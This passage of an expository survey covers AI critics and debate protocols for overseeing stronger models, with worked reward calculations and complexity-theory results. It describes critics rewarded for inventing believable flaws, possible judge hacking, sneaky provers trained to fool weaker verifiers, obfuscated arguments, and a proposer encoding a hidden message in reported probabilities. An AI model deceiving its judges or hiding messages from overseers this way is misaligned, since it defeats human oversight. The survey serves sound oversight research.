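Longer critiques caught more bugs, but they also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated many candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

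r + λh,

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of passages that the critique comments on, and λ sets how much each extra comment is worth. A higher λ produces longer critiques. Adding a person improved the trade-off. Contractors who started from the model's comments and deleted the bad ones caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer inventions.

### When inventing a flaw pays

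CriticGPT's reward came from predicted human approval, so a critic trained this way can get a higher reward by inventing a flaw that people believe. A simple calculation shows how large a penalty would remove this incentive.

Suppose that a critic faces a sound proposal. It earns 0 if it concedes. If it objects anyway, it fools the judge with probability s and earns 1, or fails and pays a penalty c. The expected reward for objecting is

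s − (1 − s)c.

Conceding is better only when this is negative, which means that

c > s / (1 − s).

For a judge who accepts 30% of false objections, any penalty above 0.43 times the reward for a successful objection is enough. For a judge who accepts 80%, the penalty must be more than four times the reward.

The penalty also applies to true objections that the judge wrongly rejects. If the judge accepts a true objection with probability t, the critic will raise it only when c is below t / (1 − t). A suitable penalty therefore exists only if t is greater than s.

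| False objections accepted (s) | True objections accepted (t) | Penalties that deter false objections but not true ones |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 0.43 to 9 |
| 80% | 90% | 4 to 9 |
| 80% | 70% | None |

The same judge may be in the second row for obvious flaws and in the third for subtle ones. With a penalty of 5, an objection that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an expected reward of 0.4, while one accepted 70% of the time has an expected reward of −0.8. The critic would not raise the second objection, although a judge probably needs more help with subtle flaws than with obvious ones.

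A critic is also often unsure whether a flaw is real. With the judge in the first row and a penalty of 1, objecting benefits the critic on average whenever the chance that the flaw is real exceeds one in three. With a penalty of 4, the chance must exceed five in six.

The value of s also changes during training, because training favours the false objections that work best. If s rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the smallest adequate penalty rises from 0.43 to 1.5. A developer who set the penalty at 1 would get honest concessions at first and spurious critiques later. The same problem arises in debate training.

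### A second check on the reported flaws

Known labels remove part of this problem, because the critic then has to match the label and not persuade a judge. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic for competition proofs in this way. The critic, which they call a verifier, reads a problem, a proof and a set of marking rules. It lists the faults it finds and gives a grade of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or missing details, or 0 for a fatally flawed one. Mathematicians had already graded a sample of proofs, and the critic's reward was

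1 − |g − e|,

where g is the critic's grade and e is the expert's.

This reward depends only on the grade. If a proof fails at its tenth step, a critic can report a nonexistent flaw in the third step, give a grade of 0 and still receive the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, on experts' marks for a sample of the critic's analyses. The meta-verifier assesses whether the reported flaws exist and justify the grade. They then multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so a correct grade with a worthless explanation received no reward.

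The average score for the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier assigned those scores, and training had rewarded the critic for earning high scores from it, so some of the increase could be due to judge hacking.

A second check helps by lowering s in the penalty calculation. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of false objections and 90% of true ones, and the second check passes 25% of the false ones and 90% of the true ones. Then s falls to 0.2 and t to 0.81, and any penalty between 0.25 and about 4.3 works. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. If both checks accept the same invented flaw, the second adds little. Shao and colleagues eventually trained one model to do both jobs, which makes independence harder to assume.

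They also trained the proposer to grade its own proofs. Its reward was 0.76 times the critic's grade for the proof plus 0.24 times a mark for the accuracy and quality of its self-assessment. A proposer that submits a hopeless proof gets 0 if it rates the proof perfect and 0.24 if it honestly explains why the proof fails. A sound proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1. But a flawed proof also gets 1 if the critic and the proposer both rate it perfect and the meta-verifier approves the proposer's explanation, so the incentive to be honest depends on the critic's ability to find flaws.

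As the proofs became harder to grade, Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The critic examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on each reported fault. A proof received a low grade if the vote upheld enough of the harshest analyses, and a grade of 1 if it upheld no reported fault. This process completely replaced human graders in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks found that its grades agreed well with those of experts.

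A grade of 1 doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct, but the method worked well in the final tests. The system searched until it found a proof that passed 64 separate checks or ran out of attempts, and experts then graded the best proofs. By their grading, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Competition proofs are fairly short, so these results don't establish that 64 checks would be enough for a long research paper.

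### Learning from planted errors

Expert labels are expensive, and labels for one model's mistakes may not suit the next model. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of this labelling with a game between a critic and a "sneaky generator", a model that plants errors.

1. A model solves a mathematics problem in steps, and a program picks one of them.
2. The sneaky generator rewrites that step to introduce an error.
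3. The solver finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The alteration counts as an error only if the original led to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered version never did.
4. The critic reads the problem, the earlier steps and the altered step, and decides whether the step is correct. If it catches the error, it earns 1 and the generator loses 1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed.

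The critic also has to judge unaltered steps, so it can't win by objecting to everything. The test in the third step needs an answer key, and it measures whether a step derails the solver, which a true but unhelpful step could also do. The reward depends on the critic's verdict and not on its explanation, so it has the loophole that Shao and colleagues closed.

On ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions with human-marked errors, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% over two rounds. Two other benchmarks give separate results for sound and faulty steps. PRM800K contains human-labelled steps, and DeltaBench contains steps from much longer chains of reasoning. The last row shows results for an ordinary language model that Chen and colleagues prompted to act as a critic.

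| Critic | PRM800K: sound steps accepted | PRM800K: faulty steps caught | DeltaBench: sound steps accepted | DeltaBench: faulty steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| After one round | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| After two rounds | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.6% | 85.2% | 3.3% | 95.0% |

Llama caught 95% of the faulty steps in DeltaBench because it flagged nearly every step. The first round of the game made the trained critic harsher on one benchmark and more lenient on the other.

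These benchmarks contain equal numbers of sound and faulty steps, while a good proposer's steps are mostly sound. Suppose one step in twenty is faulty and the critic performs as it did on PRM800K after two rounds. In 1,000 steps, it would catch 38 of the 50 errors but also object to 239 sound steps. About six out of seven objections would be wrong, and a judge who learned this might start ignoring the critic's objections.

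The game improves the critic only if the generator and critic are well matched. After one round, the sneaky generator fooled the improved critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues reached the final 77.7% by pairing the generator with the older, weaker critic instead.

### Training the proposer to be easier to check

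In prover–verifier games, by contrast, the proposer (the prover) learns to write solutions that a weaker judge (the verifier) can check, and the judge learns to recognize bad ones. Neither has to state an objection. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to grade-school mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model that scored how likely each solution was to be correct. In the main experiment, it had about a thousandth of the proposer's training compute.

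The game has two goals. Completeness means that the helpful proposer gives correct solutions and the judge accepts them. Soundness means that the judge rejects every incorrect solution, even from a proposer that is trying to deceive it. Each round of training has two stages:

1. The judge trains on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds, with an answer key to label them.
2. The proposer trains in two roles. The helpful role earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the judge, and the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it.

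The sneaky solutions then enter the judge's next training set, so the proposer has to find new tricks. In an example from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In an early round, the sneaky solution calculated 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, but did the rest of the arithmetic correctly to reach 75.

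Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge solutions within 45 seconds each. When the proposer had trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and hard to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. After the game, people judged the helpful proposer's solutions about as well as they had judged the original model's. But the proposer's accuracy improved only about half as much as it had with training for correct answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% after the game and 80% after training for correct answers alone.

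People also became worse at spotting the sneaky proposer's errors as training went on. This result is from a pilot study with design flaws, but it suggests tricks that work on a small model can also work on people.

With a judge ten times smaller than the main one, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. A judge as large as the proposer did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a very weak judge may be unable to check the work at all.

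Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the proposer's job between two models. A solver trains only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution so that a weaker judge can check it. The translator must keep the solver's final answer. On similar problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a proposer trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3%. That proposer may have done especially badly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

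The translator has to preserve the solver's answer but not its reasoning, so it may produce a neat justification that played no part in how the solver reached it. This is a problem for an overseer who wants to know how the solver reasons, though not for a judge who only wants to know whether the answer is right and can check the new argument.

Both versions of the game need an answer key for training. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained this way will also write checkable solutions to questions without an answer key, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this.

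### Learning when to give in

A proposer also has to decide whether an objection justifies revising its solution. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model directly on this decision. The proposer first solves a mathematics problem. If its answer is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake without correcting it, and if its answer is right, a misleading critic invents one. The proposer must then keep or revise its solution without being told which critic it is facing.

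The proposer earns a reward if its final answer is correct, and a larger one if its first answer was also correct. The helpful critic earns a reward when the proposer corrects a wrong answer, and the misleading critic earns one when the proposer abandons a right answer. The proposer would abandon its correct answers if it always gave in to criticism, and would keep all its mistakes if it never did.

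After two rounds of training, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of harder problems rose from 49.4% to 51.7%. Its accuracy at judging whether a given step was correct rose much more, from 55.4% to 67.5%, where guessing would score 50%. On grade-school problems, rechecking answers slightly lowered the original model's accuracy but slightly raised the trained model's.

Wang and colleagues also trained one version with only the helpful critic and another with only the misleading one, and both became worse at correcting themselves than the original model. If every critic is helpful, any objection means the answer is wrong, so the proposer need not read it. If every critic is misleading, the proposer can ignore them all. The proposer learns to assess objections only when its training includes both true and false ones.

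The misleading critic can also be used to measure s. As training progressed, the proposer went from resisting an untrained misleading critic 24.0% of the time to 56.3%. If the proposer were the judge in the penalty calculation, s would fall from 0.76 to about 0.44, and the smallest adequate penalty would fall from 3.2 to 0.8. But the misleading critic was also improving, and a proposer from the first round did worst against a critic from the second.

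### Tests on research proofs

FindTheFlaws, a collection by Recchia and colleagues, pairs long solutions with experts' notes on where the errors are, so researchers can test whether a critic found the real error.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) applied a similar standard to much harder material. The test used 21 AI-written proofs, 11 valid and 10 invalid. The problems came from First Proof, the set of research questions that Corneli's AI provers also attempted. To score on an invalid proof, a checker had to reject it and identify a faulty step.

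Sun's AI agent splits a proof into small steps and tries to write out each one in more detail, with a source or proof for every outside theorem. It may mark a step as flawed only if it can produce an "explicit flaw witness", such as a false statement, an invalid inference or a theorem whose conditions don't hold. It then re-examines the supposed flaw and can withdraw it. If it can neither verify nor refute the remaining steps after repeated attempts, it rejects the proof.

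| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof at once | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The figures are averages over three runs. Sun's agent was the only method in the table that accepted no invalid proofs, but reading one sentence at a time gave the same total. With so few proofs, a difference of one or two means little. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when asked to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that Gemini's training data included material about these problems. This is plausible because the problems are public, but nobody has confirmed it. If the training data did not include such material, the elaborate procedure may be unnecessary.

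The agent rejected three valid proofs because they relied on conventions that the text left unstated. Two divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix that the problem described as positive semidefinite. Such a matrix can have a zero on its diagonal, which makes the division impossible, but specialists assume that the diagonal is positive in this kind of problem. The third proof relied on a group being linear, which researchers in that field take for granted. When Sun gave the agent a reference solution and the problem's original conditions, it accepted the third proof.

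A matrix with a zero on its diagonal, like the trivial group, is a real counterexample to the claim as written, so requiring a witness doesn't exclude such objections. The agent was supposed to withdraw complaints about unstated conventions on its second look, but it let the matrix objection stand. A penalty would hardly help either, because a judge from outside the field might accept this objection 95% of the time, and the penalty would then have to exceed 19 to deter it.

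### Objections in prose and objections a judge can run

The same objection can be easy or hard to check, depending on its form. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a program was supposed to open files only in the folder /safedir, but it checked only whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT flagged this as insecure because users could get around it with links or similarly named folders. A judge has to know something about file paths to assess that comment. The critic could instead have given the path /safedir2/secret.txt, which begins with the same characters but lies outside the folder. Anyone can run the program on this path and see whether it opens the file.

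Saunders and colleagues built artificial tasks around objections of this kind. One asked a model to add 505,579 and 900,050, and it answered 1,505,629. The critique was that one particular digit should be 4. In another task, a model looked for values to satisfy a long logical formula, and the critique was that its values failed to satisfy one particular clause. A simple program could confirm either critique, so an invented flaw would have almost no chance of success. When s is close to 0, even a tiny penalty deters false objections, and true ones remain worth raising.

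Many real faults have no counterexample. A proof may reach a true conclusion but skip a difficult step, or a summary may leave out the most important fact. Under their marking rules, Shao and colleagues deduct marks for missing details and for citing a result without proving it. A critic rewarded only for confirmed counterexamples would have no reason to mention these faults.

When a proof seems to have a gap, the critic can ask for more detail, as Dutilh Novaes's Skeptic does. If the proposer fills the gap, the judge doesn't have to decide whether the complaint was fair, and the critic has more precise steps to attack. Sun's agent similarly tries to write out the missing detail itself. A developer could limit these requests with a small penalty for each one and keep larger penalties for prose objections that the judge rejects. None of these projects tried that combination.

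## What debate theory guarantees, and under what assumptions

Debate theory describes which claims a weak judge could settle if both sides argued as well as they could, whereas experiments with trained critics measure how well particular models find particular flaws. The theory's results are exact, but each depends on assumptions about what the two sides can compute, how they lay out the argument and how the judge behaves.

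### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following game:

1. Two AI debaters receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most useful true information.
4. Each debater tries to win, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

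Their example is choosing a holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison, because each debater picks the point it expects to be decisive. A debater that switches to Hawaii should lose, since it has abandoned its original answer.

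The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in any real setting is an empirical question, but they also describe idealised conditions under which honesty wins. In most later versions, one debater, the proposer, defends an answer and the other, the critic, attacks it.

### Halving the dispute

Suppose a proposer claims that there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are actually 25. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't want to count them all. So the proposer must say how many primes are below 50 and how many are from 50 to 99. If the two figures add up to 26, at least one is wrong. The critic points to a wrong one, and the proposer must split that range the same way.

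| Range in dispute | Primes in the range | Proposer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | 25 | 26 |
| 50 to 99 | 10 | 11 |
| 75 to 99 | 4 | 5 |
| 88 to 99 | 2 | 3 |
| 94 to 99 | 1 | 2 |
| 97 to 99 | 1 | 2 |
| 99 | 0 | 1 |

The proposer ends up claiming that 99 is prime, and the judge can see that 99 = 9 × 11. Irving and colleagues use the same method to settle counts too large for anyone to check one number at a time.

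A million-step argument works in the same way. The proposer states what the argument has established halfway through, and the critic says whether the flaw comes before or after that point. Repeating this halves the number of disputed steps each time, so about 20 rounds lead to a single step (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), and the judge checks only that step. An argument of a billion steps would take about 30 rounds.

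Computer scientists use the name PSPACE for the problems that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. (A moderate amount here means one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) Irving and colleagues showed that debate can settle every such problem with a judge who does only a moderate amount of work. The proof treats a debate as a statement of the form

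∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …),

where q is the question, the x's are the debaters' moves, and H is the judge's rule for deciding. In words, the proposer has an opening move such that, whatever the critic replies, the proposer has an answer, and so on until the judge accepts. For every problem in PSPACE there is a rule H that makes this statement true exactly when the answer is yes. If both sides play perfectly, the judge reaches the right verdict.

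Perfect play is a very strong assumption. In the table, the critic had to know the true number of primes in each range to say which half was wrong. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem as an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described what can happen when the critic doesn't know which half is wrong. When Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people, they found that a dishonest debater could often construct an obfuscated argument, meaning one with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

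The simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen because its factors are extremely hard to find. Quick tests show that it is not prime. A dishonest proposer can still argue that it is prime by picking a number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. One of these claims must be false. A critic who could always tell which one was false could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range. A critic who can't factor the number knows that the argument is flawed but can't locate the flaw.

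Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them faulty, and the critic can only guess which. On average, the critic names the faulty step in one debate out of 1,000. In the rest, the judge checks a sound step and sides with the proposer, so the false claim wins 99.9% of the time. A true claim with 1,000 sound steps wins every time, and the difference is far too small for a judge to notice in one debate. The critic would have to check 950 different steps to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw. Penalties for failed objections can discourage the critic from guessing at all. With a one-in-1,000 chance of being right, the critic gains on average from objecting only if the penalty is below about a thousandth of the reward.

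Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Obfuscated arguments are long and fail if any one part fails, but so do many honest arguments. The RSA-2048 example is somewhat artificial, because a judge could probably tell that a proof of a primality test is easier to inspect than a search for factors. Barnes and Christiano found no such difference in the physics questions they used. An expert may know the answer to one of these questions from long experience, without a step-by-step reason that an outsider could check.

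Lakatos's cylinder put the class in a similar position, because the theorem's conclusion was false for the cylinder even though every visible step of the proof looked sound. But anyone could check the cylinder, so it refuted the theorem at once, and the class could look for the cause afterwards. A critic facing an obfuscated argument has no such checkable counterexample. If the critic could name a factor of RSA-2048, one division would end the debate without anyone having to find the faulty step.

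The errors also differ, since an obfuscated argument contains a false step, while the proof that failed for the cylinder left out an assumption. Halving can find a false step but may miss a missing assumption. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by letting the critic in each round dispute whether the stated subclaims support the answer, instead of disputing a subclaim. Later theorems mostly assume that this question is settled. They use an agreed rule for combining subclaims, which must give the right answer whenever all the subclaims are right.

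### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid obfuscated arguments is to require the proposer to write out every step in a form that a person could check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the proposer does this, the critic points to one step, and the judge checks it. A machine critic can go through a million written steps one at a time, which would be a lot of work for a person.

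All parties must know the procedure the argument follows. In the paper's example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn and gives instructions for choosing and combining studies. In another version, the proposer writes the plan and a justification for it, which the critic may also attack. If the procedure takes T steps and human answers never vary, the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and does work roughly proportional to T log T. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

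Human answers do vary, so the paper also covers a judge who accepts each step with some probability. This version needs a further condition, which limits how much small changes in those probabilities can affect the outcome:

|P(yes with judge O) − P(yes with judge O′)| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any one question).

If K is 3 and two judges never differ by more than one percentage point on a single step, the overall result differs by less than three points. When the right answer is yes, an honest proposer then wins with probability at least 3/5. When the right answer is no and the critic is honest, any proposer wins with probability at most 2/5. If the majority result of 101 independent debates decided the answer, the honest side would win about 98% of the time.

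Long chains of reasoning usually violate the condition. Suppose a chain has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and the chance of accepting each one falls from 100% to 99.9%. The chance of accepting all of them then falls to 37%, so K must be more than 600. The theorem saves work only when K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps, which here is about 32.

The number of human judgements of the disputed step is constant but large. Even with K = 1, the published formula gives about 20 million. Its constants are sufficient for the proof but presumably far from the best possible.

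The larger difficulty is writing everything out, because the version of an argument that a human can check may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short (*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*). The proposer then has to go back to splitting the claim and expanding only the disputed part, which brings back the obfuscated argument problem.

### A critic who states probabilities

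Prover–estimator debate, from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. Each round works as follows:

1. The proposer (the prover) splits the current claim into a small number of subclaims.
2. The critic (the estimator) says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The proposer chooses one subclaim for the next round and says whether the critic's probability is too high, too low or about right.
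4. The proposer gains if the critic's estimates later move in the predicted direction, and loses if they move the other way. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the estimate.

Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The critic gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the proposer picks is probably true, so the critic's estimate is off by only 0.1. If the proposer hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Because the proposer can't find the flaw either, it gains very little from an obfuscated argument.

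A critic can express mild doubt about every part of a sound argument, and an honest proposer can overcome this only if the argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. Suppose a claim depends on what most studies found, and two thirds of them support it. Overturning the claim would require reversing at least a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. Now suppose a conclusion needs all of 1,000 steps to be correct. A single error at a random step gives each step only a 0.1% chance of being wrong but always makes the argument fail, so ρ is 1,000.

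With d rounds of splitting, an honest proposer who knows the answers and has a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any critic. For any proposer, there is a critic with moderately more computing power that limits the average payoff to

P(the proposer's answer is correct) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η can be made small by giving the critic more computing power. Wrong answers therefore lower the best payoff a proposer can hope for. If training reaches the right equilibrium and honest stable arguments are nearly always available, the proposer answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is a small error that depends on those conditions.

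This guarantee is an average over many questions, so the verdict on any particular one may still be wrong. The critic's winning strategy may also depend on the proposer's. The proof constructs a suitable critic using the true answers, so developers could not build one that way and would have to hope that training finds one as good. The rewards are also small. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the honest proposer's guaranteed payoff is 1/4,096.

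A true claim loses the debate if its only known arguments are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. They suggest that mathematical proofs may be the typical unstable case, and that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for the rest. The first version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, but three researchers who later joined the project found that this broke the main result. The July 2026 revision uses the definition above.

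### A guarantee for every question

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gave a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. The proposer again splits its claim into subclaims, but also commits to an answer for each one. If the critic shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, the proposer loses. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim.

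The critic doesn't need to know which answers are wrong. It gives each subclaim a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 so that, for every set B of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion,

Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 (summed over the subclaims in B).

The critic gives each subclaim a weight tᵢ, so that any set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. It chooses the weights with the smallest possible total, ρ, and then picks one subclaim at random, each with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the conclusion is false, reversing all the proposer's false answers would overturn it, so those answers have a combined weight of at least 1. The critic therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

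Suppose the proposer claims that 66 of 99 papers support a method, and that a majority is enough. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 answers are false. An answer chosen at random from the 66 is then false with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. If the proposer had claimed only 50 of the 99, one false answer would overturn the majority. The critic could object that the argument was too sensitive, and the proposer would lose even if all 50 answers were true.

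Over d rounds, the critic exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, no matter how the proposer argues. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that minimum is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 debates would give a 95% chance of exposing the claim. Checking every paper at every level would mean examining 99⁵ (about 9.5 billion) items. An honest proposer always wins if it can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument. Honesty is the best strategy for each side regardless of what the other does. The guarantee holds for each question separately.

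This does not help with the million-step argument. Both halves must hold at each split, so ρ is 2, and after 20 rounds the guaranteed chance of reaching the flaw is 1/2²⁰. The critic would do about as well by picking one of the million steps at random. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves a matching lower bound. If the critic and judge can learn whether steps hold only by asking for human judgements, no protocol can reliably check the argument with far fewer than ρᵈ judgements. The 20 halvings described earlier worked only because the critic already knew where the flaw was.

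### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits of a debate a judge must read, where a bit is a single yes-or-no answer. They treat a computation as a network of tiny operations called gates. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. For a network of about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate the critic has named, then three more for its output and two inputs. In general, the number of bits is at most

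log₂(number of gates) + 3.

The main theorem is that the judge can decide a problem by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, exactly when the problem is in a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n of them. Choosing what to read at random and tolerating some error saves at most about three bits.

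The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the obfuscated argument problem. It also measures how much the judge reads, not how long the judge thinks. A judge can check a gate almost instantly, but an expert may need an afternoon to decide whether a study has a serious flaw.

### Judges who make consistent errors

These theorems define correctness by the judge's answers to small questions, so the correct verdict is the one the judge would reach after examining every step. If the judge accepts any step that begins "it is easy to see", a verdict that rests on a false step of that kind can still count as correct.

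Random errors are easier to deal with than systematic ones because a majority vote reduces them. If each of five judges independently gets a step right 80% of the time, a majority of them is right 94% of the time. But judges who share a misconception all give the same wrong answer, and a dishonest proposer can exploit this by building its argument so that the misconception keeps them from noticing the flaw. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate leaves open whether any protocol could cope with a judge who is consistently wrong on a limited set of questions. Irving and colleagues had already worried that people judge arguments by their prior beliefs, and suggested finding out which kinds of question people can't judge reliably.

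Errors can do more damage during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) models debaters who don't know the judge's rule in advance. Questions arrive one at a time, the debaters argue, and they see the verdict but never the true answer. If the judge is reliable and the debaters cooperate without using chance, the smallest number of wrong answers they can guarantee is exactly a quantity called the debate learning dimension, d, which the paper calculates from the set of rules the judge might be using. (This d is unrelated to the number of rounds.)

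If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of wrong answers can grow in proportion to k × d. In ordinary learning from examples, where k of the labels are wrong, the extra mistakes grow roughly in proportion to k alone. One of the paper's examples has a single fact to learn, which is whether the answers are all yes or all no. With a reliable judge, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long training lasts. But if the judge gives 1,000 wrong verdicts on average, no strategy can guarantee fewer than about 1,500 mistakes.

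The paper also finds that opposing debaters may learn less than cooperating ones. If a developer rewards the critic only for winning and compares strategies by their worst case, a useless critic rates as well as any other, because a proposer who is always right can win every round. Counting only the losses that the critic could have avoided solves this problem. But in another example, debaters who are optimal by this improved standard can still get half of all questions wrong, while cooperating debaters with the same judge get at most one wrong. These small constructed examples show that competition can fail, but not how often it would.

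### What else a debate can convey

A proposer can also win honestly while using the debate for another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The proposer correctly argues that it is, but chooses its evidence to make the judge also suspect neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

In doubly-efficient debate with a variable judge, the proposer can provably reveal a hidden message through the probabilities it reports. It must report one at each step, and the critic tolerates small inaccuracies, so the proposer can shift every report slightly up or down depending on the message. With K = 1, shifts of less than 1/2,400 change its chance of winning by less than 1.5 percentage points. The information revealed about the message grows at least in proportion to the square of the shift times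 the number of steps, until there is nothing left to reveal. With shifts close to 1/2,400, revealing the message would take on the order of six million steps.

As a remedy, Holland and colleagues let the critic challenge the average error over a window of recent steps. With a window of 256 steps, a proposer that keeps shifting its reports by 1/2,400 wins less than 1% of the time, while an honest proposer with a true claim wins at least 60%. Smaller shifts require longer windows and so more work for the judge. The check detects only this pattern of shifts, so a proposer might still slant a debate through its choice of true evidence.

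### Fixed claims and revisable claims

Debate fixes the claim and narrows the dispute to one step, while Lakatos's dialogue lets both the claim and the meaning of its terms change. In the prime-counting example, the proposer claimed 15 primes below 50 and 11 above. Suppose the proposer may change these figures to 16 and 10 after the critic has chosen to examine the upper half. The upper count is now correct, but the error has moved to the lower half, which nobody is examining.

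The proposer might even defend the new figures by saying that it counts 1 as a prime, which would make 26 primes below 100. Like monster-barring, this defense keeps the wording but changes a definition, and it would save a claim that was false as the judge understood it.

Each of the main guarantees needs something to stay fixed.

| Result | What must stay fixed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE by halving | The answer and every midpoint already stated | A false whole must leave a false half |
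| Doubly-efficient debate | The written argument and the procedure | The critic chooses one step from a complete text |
| Prover–estimator debate | The answer and the meaning of each subclaim | Payoffs compare successive estimates of the same subclaim |
| *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* | All the proposer's answers in a round | The 1/ρ chance applies to answers given before the critic chooses |
| *Debate is efficient with your time* | A function known to everyone | The judge looks up one gate in a known network |

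The theory of learning also assumes that each question has one right answer that stays the same. A confirmed counterexample doesn't depend on these assumptions. It refutes the version of the claim it was aimed at, whatever the proposer says next.

Barnes and Christiano found in their tests with people that dishonest debaters made vague statements and chose a convenient meaning later. Their remedy, cross-examination, is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can then question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate has continued. A critic could ask the copy whether 1 counts as a prime, and show the judge if its answer conflicts with what the debater said later. This would expose many cases of monster-barring, but an honest proposer may never have considered the awkward case. If someone had asked Cauchy whether a cylinder was a polyhedron, he might have chosen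 a meaning then, and his answer wouldn't have shown what he had meant before.

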